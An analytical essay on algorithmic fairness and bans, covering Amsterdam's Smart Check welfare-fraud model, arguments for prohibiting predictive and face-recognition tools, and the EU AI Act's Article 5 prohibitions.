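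The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This aim is reasonable, but it does not give innocent people equal protection. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 28 percent chance of being flagged (15/53), and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 38 percent chance (15/40).

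Dutch law left the choice to the city. In *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) use Smart Check and Rotterdam's system to argue that general legal duties, such as giving reasons and taking care, are too abstract to settle which variables or performance measures an agency should use. They propose "algoprudence", a growing collection of published, non-binding opinions on particular cases that later developers could consult as lawyers consult precedents.

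### The first test and the reweighting

The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

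The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Overall, though, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, as in the hiring example, targeting only the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities. Here is how such a correction works, using invented numbers for 100 files from each group.

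| Type of file | Number of files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before the weighting, 40 percent of Western files and 60 percent of non-Western ones are worth investigating. Afterwards, both figures are 50 percent. Nationality is not an input to the model, but some of the inputs may be more common in one group, such as a certain pattern of addresses. In the original files, such a pattern could raise an applicant's score simply because non-Western applicants had it more often. In the weighted files, it should affect the score only as far as it helps predict errors within each group. The developers needed people's nationalities to calculate the weights, so an agency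 may still have to collect a sensitive characteristic that it leaves out of the model.

The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

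The bias against men persisted after the reweighting. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighting increased that difference. The false discovery rate, or the share of flags that were wrong, had also been higher for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, and this gap grew substantially. A model that becomes stricter with Dutch applicants and more lenient with others will tend to add doubtful flags for the first group and remove them for the second.

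Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the next phase, took the results as a reason to go ahead. The city listed Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms and prepared to use it on real applicants.

### The pilot

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, but accounts of the pilot's dates differ. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials set March as the starting date, while Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and its register entry lists April to July as the planned period, so April is the most likely start.

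A more important disagreement concerns the caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, fits the second account better. According to the entry, the model labelled every application, and an enforcement employee then checked the flagged ones. Other staff handled the rest and could still refer an application for investigation. This process included human review, but it did not produce independent human decisions about the same people to compare with the model's.

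The journalists found that the model now led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. So were applicants with children, a difference the city had not looked for.

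Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was "inconclusive". The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they worked from detailed counts that the city had calculated for them, while Openresearch.amsterdam provides no figures for its performance claims. But if caseworkers did not independently assess the same applications, any comparison between them and the model depends on earlier files, and neither account can show how well the caseworkers would have done that summer.

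"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the findings on bias. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Women would be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a model that treated the sexes identically would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five by chance. The same percentage would be stronger evidence of bias if it were based on more wrong flags. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

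Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that the tool not discriminate, but could not show with certainty that it didn't. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though existing staff did much of the work and the true figure is uncertain. The projected savings would have covered that amount in less than three months, but they assumed that Smart Check would outperform caseworkers, which the journalists' figures do not support.

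### Which faults were ordinary mistakes?

Part of the failure came from the training data and had little to do with the theorem. The developers trained the model on files of people who had already aroused suspicion, then used it on everyone who applied. City staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients.

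The original model had a recall of 44 percent and a false positive rate of 26 percent for Dutch applicants. At those rates, if only 7 in 100 applications were worth investigating, the model would correctly flag about 3 of those 7 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 93, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The real result would probably be better than this rough estimate, because most applicants look less suspicious than the people in the training files. Still, a threshold that seems sensible for the training data can be much too low for the public.

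Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low in the pilot and that the city could easily have raised it. Investigating a random sample of applications would have given the developers more representative data, though it would have meant investigating more innocent people. The labels were harder to fix because they relied on staff's judgements of what was worth investigating, which the city admitted were subjective. Adding more files labelled the same way would not have made those judgements less subjective.

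The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but might have left women and Dutch nationals with more than their share of the wrong ones. The reweighting had balanced the groups in a set of old investigations, but that didn't guarantee the same balance among new applicants with different circumstances. Chance may also have contributed. The new bias ran in the same directions as the caseworkers' bias. Enforcement staff decided which of the model's flags were mistaken, so their own tendencies may have affected the count and produced this match, but nobody has established this.

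### Was Smart Check unfixable?

Before the pilot began, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting this could leave it unfair to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The widening gap for parents supports him, since correcting for one group did make the results less fair for another that the city was not checking. Developers could check parents too, but the pilot was too small to give a clear answer even for men and women, let alone for every combination of groups.

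De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it "fundamentally" cannot predict. This objection applies less to Smart Check than to a bail score, because the tool assessed applications people had already submitted, and an investigator could often find out whether one was wrong. The pilot better supported his more practical complaint, made in November 2023, that the city had not shown the tool to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

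In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) takes a similar view of the limits of measurement but doesn't call every such tool unfixable. She argues that metrics and technical corrections can never be enough to detect and prevent discrimination, because the risk also depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can get a wrong decision reversed in time. For Smart Check, a false positive that led to a quick phone call would have been much less serious than one that led to a home visit and a delayed payment.

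After dropping Smart Check, the city returned to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

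They are right in one respect, because the theorem applies to any process that sorts people into flagged and unflagged. When base rates differ, caseworkers cannot equalise precision, recall and false positive rates either. De Zwart's point about combinations of groups also applies to caseworkers, as Berkers observed. The conflict between fairness measures is therefore a weak reason to prefer people to software. Evidence that people make fewer or less harmful mistakes would be a better reason, but the pilot probably did not include the comparison needed to show this.

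The Participation Council's objection still holds despite this reply, because the council was not defending the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. If only 3 percent of applications are fraudulent and staff flag 7 percent, more than half of the flagged applications are not fraudulent, even if staff catch every case of fraud. The council thought so little fraud did not justify so much intrusion. The city could answer that honest mistakes also leave people in debt, so counting only fraud understates the benefit of investigating. But a more accurate model would not settle how much intrusion is acceptable to prevent those debts.

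Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and with the constant demands for paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Bodaar has since ruled out using AI again to evaluate applicants. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

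## Why forbid a tool instead of repairing it?

When Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop building Smart Check, the developers responded by improving it. Critics who want to forbid automated decision systems give at least five reasons, often several at once, and each rests on different facts. A more accurate tool would answer some of these objections and strengthen others.

### Some tools do not work

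The simplest argument for a ban is that some tools do not work and cannot be repaired. Such a tool harms the people it misjudges and benefits nobody, so a government loses nothing by forbidding it.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven did harm because the technology failed. In one of them, New York's transit authority tested face recognition, recorded a 100 percent error rate, and went ahead with the programme anyway. They complain that even critics tend to assume these products work. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly compare the selection rates of different groups and rarely check whether the software picks good employees, so a tool that chose applicants at random could pass.

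Developers could repair many of the faults in this collection, such as design mistakes and missing safety features. But Raji and colleagues also describe "conceptually impossible" tasks, in which the data has no plausible connection to what the tool is meant to detect. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Removing the bias would not have made the software work, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal.

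Emotion recognition software is a less obvious example. It analyses a picture of a face and classifies the person as angry, happy or afraid. Developers usually train it on photographs that other people have labelled, so it learns which emotion an onlooker would name and has no record of what the person in the photograph felt. The legal scholars Veale and Borgesius, whom Raji and colleagues quote, object that these programs use "oversimplified, questionable taxonomies" and rely on the false assumption that expressions mean the same thing in every culture and situation.

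An invented example shows why more accurate software might not help. Suppose angry people scowl 40 percent of the time, and everyone else scowls 10 percent of the time because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. If 50 of 1,000 travellers at an airport are angry, a program that flagged exactly those who scowled as angry would flag 20 angry travellers and 95 others. More than 80 percent of the people it flagged would not be angry, even though it had detected every scowl correctly.

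How closely faces match feelings is an empirical question, and a program that also used voice, words and context might do better. So the claim that emotion recognition is impossible needs evidence about people as well as software. Raji and colleagues admit that arguments of this type can rest on contested philosophical grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice. Stark and Hutson (2022) have fewer reservations in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, and want lawmakers to treat any software that infers character from appearance as inherently unfair and deceptive. They also call it oppressive, an objection that would apply even if the software worked.

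### Seven flaws in predictive scores

Few critics think that a bail score or a credit score is impossible in this sense. Wang and colleagues argue that such scores have flaws that usually keep them from delivering what their developers promise. Their subject is "predictive optimization", meaning software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and so to make a decision about that person. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight important ones, including COMPAS and Allegheny's screening tool. They list seven flaws:

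1. A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A college may rightly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is about to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, since setting a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.
2. The target may be a poor substitute for what matters. A firm that hires whoever a model expects to sell the most may get staff who are rude to customers and cost it sales in the long run.
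3. The training data may describe different people. The Public Safety Assessment, another bail score, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead judges to detain too many people.
4. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A 2021 study measured 0.63. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the tool gave the right patient the higher score only 63 percent of the time.
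5. Errors fall unequally on different groups. The developers of COMPAS gave priority to scores that mean the same thing for Black and white defendants. Given the groups' different base rates, that choice made unequal false positive rates unavoidable.
6. Proper appeals use up the savings. An agency would have to explain the data and the model to each person and then review each complaint, which takes the staff time that the software was supposed to save.
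7. People adapt to the score. One proposal would have allocated donated kidneys partly by how long a model expected each patient to live after a transplant. Patients would then have had less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have been more likely to get a new one. This was one reason the proposal failed.

Wang and colleagues checked the eight tools for all seven flaws and report some evidence of every flaw in every tool. But for more than half of the 56 combinations, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, and for Velogica, a life-insurance score, it is partial for all seven flaws. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research. That explanation is plausible, but the general pattern is still less certain than the findings on the two most studied tools, COMPAS and Allegheny's.

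Their 2023 draft also claims that technical fixes cannot avoid any of the seven flaws, which is too strong. One of the eight tools is the health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness, and in a test, changing what it predicted removed most of its racial disparity. Developers could also reduce the third flaw by collecting local data.

A defender of these tools can object that people have most of the same flaws. Judges also guess at the future and use poor substitutes for what they want to know. A score only has to be better than whatever it replaces, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased.

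Wang and colleagues' best reply is that an agency has more than two options. They cite research by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS, with access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant, was hardly more accurate than a simple formula that used two, and no more accurate than volunteers with little or no training in criminal justice. If a rule that anyone can read performs nearly as well, a complex score has little benefit to outweigh its flaws. For scarce goods such as college places, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they accept that a lottery would be unsuitable for bail.

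This argument depends on how well the tools perform, and its accuracy figures date from 2021 or earlier. Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, but in the abstract they published in 2024, they described it as failing "on its own terms". That criticism would not apply to a tool that met those terms.

### More accurate tools can do more harm

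Some tools do more harm the better they work. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) argue that police should not have the technology at all, because it lets them identify people from a distance, in crowds, and without their cooperation. They add that the authorities will use a reliable system more often than an unreliable one, and that people who expect the police to identify them everywhere may be afraid to protest, worship or meet, even if the police never misidentify anyone.

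Greater accuracy leads to wider use. Suppose police scan 100,000 passengers a day at a railway station for one wanted person. If the software wrongly matches one passenger in 1,000, officers will stop 100 innocent people a day and will probably switch it off. If it wrongly matches one in a million, they will stop an innocent person about once every ten days, and will have good reason to keep it running and add more names. Error rates have fallen enough that the second case is no longer far-fetched.

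Face recognition can use photographs that already exist. Selinger and Hartzog cite a government estimate that the FBI could search about 640 million of them, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. They also cite reports that police used face recognition to find and arrest people protesting Freddie Gray's death in police custody. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for almost 30 hours. Williams later said that, even if the technology became accurate, "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database".

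In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) gives a different reason for thinking that perfecting the technology would not help. Face recognition turns faces into numbers to compare and rank, and Stark argues that this continues a long history of using measurement to sort people into races. Stark would therefore ban it for almost all purposes, with narrow exceptions such as an aid for people with impaired sight. The argument fits software that labels a face as male or female, or as belonging to a race. It is less convincing for a phone that checks whether a face is its owner's, because that check needs no racial category.

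The main objection to the argument from accuracy is that a law could restrict how the tool is used without banning it. For example, it could require police to get a warrant to search for a named suspect and forbid them to scan crowds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, backed a 2020 bill to ban federal use of face recognition but opposes a ban on private use. It would rather require companies to get a person's informed consent before collecting their faceprint, and let people sue if companies break the rule. Illinois has had a law of this type for more than a decade.

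Hartzog replies that harmless uses of facial recognition prepare the way for harmful ones. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, Hartzog and Selinger called the technology "a menace disguised as a gift". People in a crowd have always had some obscurity, because strangers could see them but not easily find out who they were. Hartzog's later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that facial recognition removes this protection, that everyday use gets people accustomed to losing it, and that American law does little to defend it. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Large-scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society* (2020) responds to the familiar claim that technology is just a tool by arguing that every tool makes some things easier, and that this one makes oppression easier.

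The two sides disagree mostly about whether limits on a powerful tool will last. The abuses Selinger and Hartzog cite happened where hardly any limits existed, so they are weak evidence of what police would do under a strict warrant rule. But if a legislature later relaxes that rule, the cameras and databases will already be in place.

The argument also has a narrow reach, because only some activities should be limited. Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that automation makes a state power easier to use, so requiring a person to take part restrains its use. He thinks this might justify keeping people involved in drone strikes. But a hospital does no more harm when a better score helps it find more of its sickest patients.

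### Judging people by what others did

A risk score comes from other people's records. If the state owes each person a judgement based on their own conduct, a score is the wrong kind of reason to jail anyone, however accurate it is. Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges similarly did not depend on their error rate.

Philosophers often illustrate the intuition with an example set in a prison yard. Of 100 prisoners, 99 attack a guard and one stands aside, and nobody can tell which one. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict on that figure alone. Courts do convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who are often right less than 99 percent of the time, so the problem can't be just the risk of error.

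Huq explains the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner was unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's colour at that moment. An eyewitness is like the friend, and a court that relies on the 99 percent figure is like the owner. If courts punished people based on such figures, a prisoner would gain nothing by staying out of the fight.

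Even so, Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. The best-known version, Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq points out that most government scores predict the future rather than assign blame for the past, and that states already act on statistics about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations. Human officials generalise too, and a machine can consider evidence about the individual. Huq answers the complaint that software gives no reasons by arguing that its designers had reasons when they chose the data and the goal, while officials often give none.

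Huq tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Such a decision would rest on sound data and meet ordinary industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes a broader right to better decisions, whether from people or machines. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers grounds ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the European right "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl would have people take part before and after the automated decision and supervise the system as a whole, and would give those affected better ways to contest the result.

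These criticisms weaken the case for a right to a human decision more than the case for a right to individual judgement. A judge who jails a young man because other young men from his district reoffended repeats the mistake built into the score, and requiring a human to decide does not prevent that. The comparison with seat belts is also weak. Seat belt laws burden everyone in a car equally, whereas pretrial detention takes away one person's freedom because of what others did. Huq accepts that a uniform burden is often easier to justify.

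Yet singling people out is not always wrong either. Car insurers charge young drivers more because of other young drivers' accidents, and most people put up with it. The objection seems stronger when the burden is more severe and when the decision implies more blame. It doesn't apply to decisions about things like water pipes, which have no claim to individual treatment. Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped an effective program for finding defective pipes, then went back to human judgment and found far fewer.

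Two intermediate positions would permit some scores. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, thinks prediction is acceptable if citizens can foresee which variables will count against them and can choose to avoid them. A court might then count a defendant's past convictions but not the neighbourhood where he grew up. A score built from hundreds of obscure variables would probably fail this test however well it performed. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) instead requires the decision-maker to take care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, with more care required when a mistake would do more harm.

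### Repair can make a tool harder to remove

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who influenced Pasquale by asking which systems deserve to be built, object to the whole effort to make AI unbiased. Their December 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, gives three reasons. Bias is a social problem, and treating it as a computing problem hides its causes. Even a successful repair can do damage, as when better data on women of colour helps to perfect a surveillance system. Worst of all, in their view, the search for fairer software distracts people from asking whether anyone should build the system. A company can admit to bias as a "strategic concession", then present each improvement as a victory while it keeps selling the product.

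Green similarly objects that human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe. Both arguments rest on the premises that a repaired tool looks legitimate, which makes it harder to remove, and that repairs use up reformers' limited time and influence. If both premises are true, critics of a harmful system should campaign against it rather than help improve it.

The premises are claims about politics, and the evidence for them is mixed. Smart Check continued for another 20 months after the Participation Council advised Amsterdam to stop, as Powles and Nissenbaum would expect. But officials ended the pilot because their own tests could not show that the tool was fair. Without the repair effort, they might not have had those results and might have put the original model into use.

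Face recognition is a clearer counterexample. Selinger and Hartzog use the research on racial and sex bias to support their case for a ban, and they credit critics with persuading IBM to leave the business and Amazon and Microsoft to suspend sales to police in 2020. Because this supposedly diversionary research helped the campaign for prohibition, the history fits Pasquale's view that the two waves complement each other better than the view that one draws effort away from the other, at least while the errors are still large enough to embarrass a company.

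Campaigning for a ban can also divert effort. Wang and colleagues note that employers buy hiring software partly because hundreds of people apply for each job. If a law bans the software, somebody still has to reject most of those applicants. The argument that repair diverts effort is more useful when the money for repair could go to something specific. For example, courts could help defendants turn up for their hearings instead of paying for better predictions of who will miss them.

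### Harm that people cannot contest or undo

Every tool makes some mistakes, and the people who suffer from them did not choose to take the risk. It is therefore unfair to expose people to these mistakes unless they can discover them and get them corrected in time. A government should forbid uses where nobody can reverse the damage or where the people affected cannot examine how the tool works, even if the tool is right most of the time.

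Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims. According to Raji and colleagues, Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening report wrongly listed an arrest record for Davone Jackson, who lost a place in low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with a nine-year-old daughter. Correcting these errors, where that happened, did not restore what Russell and Jackson had lost.

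Other victims never learn enough to complain. Wang and colleagues report that errors in criminal records have produced wrong COMPAS scores, and that defendants cannot challenge the information the software uses. None of the eight tools they examined seemed to offer an adequate way to contest a decision.

One faulty rule in MIDAS could reach thousands of households before anyone noticed a pattern, while an official with bad judgement harms the people on one caseload. This difference in scale is a reason to forbid the tool, though two objections have some force. Officials also make irreversible mistakes without software, and nobody proposes to forbid officials. The other objection is that these are faults of procedure, which an agency could fix by telling people what data it holds, letting them correct it, and continuing to pay benefits until an appeal is over.

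Appeals also have problems. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review, even to a simple algorithm, tends to produce more mistakes. This is most plausible when a reviewer sees the same data as the software and replaces its estimate with a hunch. But an appeal can bring in facts that the software never had. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one person checked the result.

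A good appeals process could therefore answer the objection for welfare, credit and housing, if the agency waits for the outcome before it acts and has the resources to hear every case. It cannot do so when the action is over before any appeal begins, as with a night in a cell or a police stop at gunpoint, so the argument supports a ban on those uses much more strongly.

### Which objections would a better tool answer?

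| Reason for a ban | Effect of a more accurate tool | What else could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not work | Removes the reason | Proof that the alternatives are worse |
| Wider use does more harm | Strengthens the reason | Limits on use that last |
| The score judges people by what others did | Leaves the reason as it was | Predictors that people can foresee and avoid |
| Repair makes the tool harder to remove | Probably strengthens the reason | Evidence that repairs lead to larger reforms |
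| People cannot contest or undo the harm | Reduces the number of victims | Appeals that come before the harm |

A campaign that relies only on a tool's present failures is risky, because developers may fix them. Someone who opposes police face recognition only because it misidentifies Black people will have no objection left once it stops doing so, and their criticism may have helped to improve it. Fixing errors doesn't answer the objection that people shouldn't be judged by others' conduct, but anyone who accepts that objection must be willing to give up a tool that would prevent real harm.

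An imaginary predictor of violent crime shows how much that could be. In a city of 100,000 adults, 1,000 will commit a serious violent crime in the next year. The tool flags 900 of them, along with 99 of the other 99,000 adults. About 90 percent of its flags are correct, which makes it far more accurate than any of the scores described so far. The city proposes to detain everyone the tool flags for a year.

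If those numbers are right, the tool works, but checking them is hard. Police record arrests, not crimes, and Huq mentions the complaint that there is no good measure of a person's propensity for violence. The city could test the tool by leaving flagged people free for a year and counting their crimes. Once it began detaining them, it would lose that evidence, because a detainee commits no crime on the street whether or not the forecast was right.

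The fear of wider use would grow. A city that had prevented 900 violent crimes would face pressure to extend the programme to burglary, or to people with slightly lower scores. A strict law might block such an extension, but the tool's success would be the best argument for changing it.

The objection to judging people by what others did would be as strong as before. All 999 detainees would lose a year of freedom for crimes they had not committed, and they could have done nothing to stay off the list unless the tool relied on conduct they could have avoided. A defender of the programme would point to the 900 victims it spares, and might also mention quarantine, in which states confine infectious people who have done nothing wrong. The comparison is a serious one because most people accept this kind of detention without guilt. But quarantine is usually short, and a medical test of the person's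 own body can end it.

No test could show that the 99 people the tool had wrongly flagged should be released. A parent falsely accused of welfare fraud can produce bank statements, because the accusation is about the past. The 99 would have to prove that they were not going to commit a crime, which they could do only by staying free and not committing one, and detention would prevent that. Better appeals would not solve this, because the problem is punishing people for a forecast. A more accurate tool would wrongly flag fewer people, but those people would still have no way to clear themselves.

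The case changes if the city uses the same score to offer people jobs, drug treatment or counselling, which they are free to refuse. Wang and colleagues hold that a tool which imposes burdens needs more justification than one which provides opportunities, and an unneeded offer of counselling does little harm. So the objections that remain even against this tool support a ban on detaining people because of a forecast, but not on making one. Someone who shares Selinger and Hartzog's doubts about legal limits would still want to forbid both, because the police would know the list existed.

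## Which tools have been banned, and have the bans lasted?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime, if the prediction is based only on a profile of that person. A city in the EU therefore probably could not use the imaginary crime predictor, even to offer people counselling. But police might be allowed to use similar software to help assess evidence of an actual burglary. The reach of most existing bans depends on details like this. American legislators have already loosened or repealed several of the best-known bans.

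### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI, and Article 5 lists the uses it forbids. The list had eight items until July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. The first eight examples below come from *Prohibited practices*, an overview that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur based on guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means.

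| Prohibited practice | Example | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves | Significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | A toy that urges children to attempt dangerous challenges | The same |
| Social scoring | A welfare agency that estimates fraud from skin colour | The treatment must be disproportionate, or the data must come from an unrelated part of life |
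| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Police who predict terrorism from facial features | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | A program that collects billions of faces from social media | Searches for particular people fall outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre that tracks its employees' anger | Medical and safety uses are legal |
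| Sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data | A platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from photos | The list of traits leaves out sex and age |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall | Police may use it for some searches and serious threats |
| Intimate images of a person without consent | An app that "undresses" people in photos | General-purpose systems with adequate safeguards are legal |
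| Child sexual abuse material | A system built to generate it | National law may allow some uses, such as safety testing |

A system is illegal under Article 5 only if it meets every condition of at least one ban. For social scoring, one question is whether the data come from an unrelated context. Amsterdam's Smart Check used information closely related to welfare, such as assets and previous benefits, so the city could probably have argued that the tool was not a social score. A European version of Allegheny County's tool would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether jail bookings and drug treatment records are unrelated to screening reports of child abuse.

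The ban on emotion recognition is also narrower than the criticism that led to it. The Act's preamble raises "serious concerns" about whether the technology works. Those concerns apply wherever it is used, including airports, yet the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the aim is to address the imbalance of power there, since an employee, for example, can hardly refuse an employer's camera. A similar imbalance exists at borders, where travellers can't easily refuse a guard's camera.

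The two new bans cover software that creates images rather than software that judges people, but they show how a developer can comply with a ban by fixing a product instead of withdrawing it. A company may not sell an image generator intended to produce intimate pictures of real people without their consent. If the generator has another purpose, the company breaks the rule only when such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The regulation's preamble suggests fixes such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

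The 2026 regulation also made repair easier by allowing developers and users of most AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Amsterdam's developers needed applicants' nationalities for a similar purpose when they reweighted their training data.

### How "solely" and "real-time" limit a ban

The ban on crime prediction applies to assessments "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. It exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity.

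Under the Act, police may not rank every resident by age, address and debts and visit those with the highest scores. But if a witness and phone records connect a man to a burglary, detectives may use software to help them judge whether he took part, because they began with evidence about him. A score like COMPAS is harder to classify because it predicts reoffending partly from a defendant's record, whose facts are verifiable but concern past crimes. The Act classes most police tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as "high-risk", so their makers may sell them but must test and document them.

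The exemption requires more than a person who approves the output. If approval were enough, a police force could avoid the ban by having someone sign off on the output, and reviewers often correct very little, as the doctors in the health-care study showed.

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, predictions about companies, or predictions that a person will commit an administrative offence. Police can therefore use forecasts to send patrols to the same poor streets every night without breaching this clause, although the people who live there may notice little difference from being targeted individually. A welfare agency may also predict who will break benefit rules, if national law treats the breach as an administrative offence.

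The term "real-time" similarly narrows the European ban on live face recognition. Police may not identify people by scanning their faces in public places if the identification happens without significant delay. There are exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, preventing a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. To use an exception, police need a national law that permits it and normally advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban does not apply if police save the footage and search it the next day. A European-style ban would therefore not have covered the search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, which used a still from a shop's security video.

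Hungary soon tested this distinction. In March 2025, six weeks after the ban took effect, its parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at forbidden assemblies, including Budapest Pride. Attending one was a minor offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), far below the four-year threshold. Using the system on the marchers was therefore plainly illegal if it was "real-time", but the government could argue that it was not if police took pictures and sent them to a forensic institute for matching. Civil liberties groups replied that the Act's definition includes short delays to prevent this kind of evasion. The march went ahead, and the police later said they would not penalise participants, which left the question unresolved.

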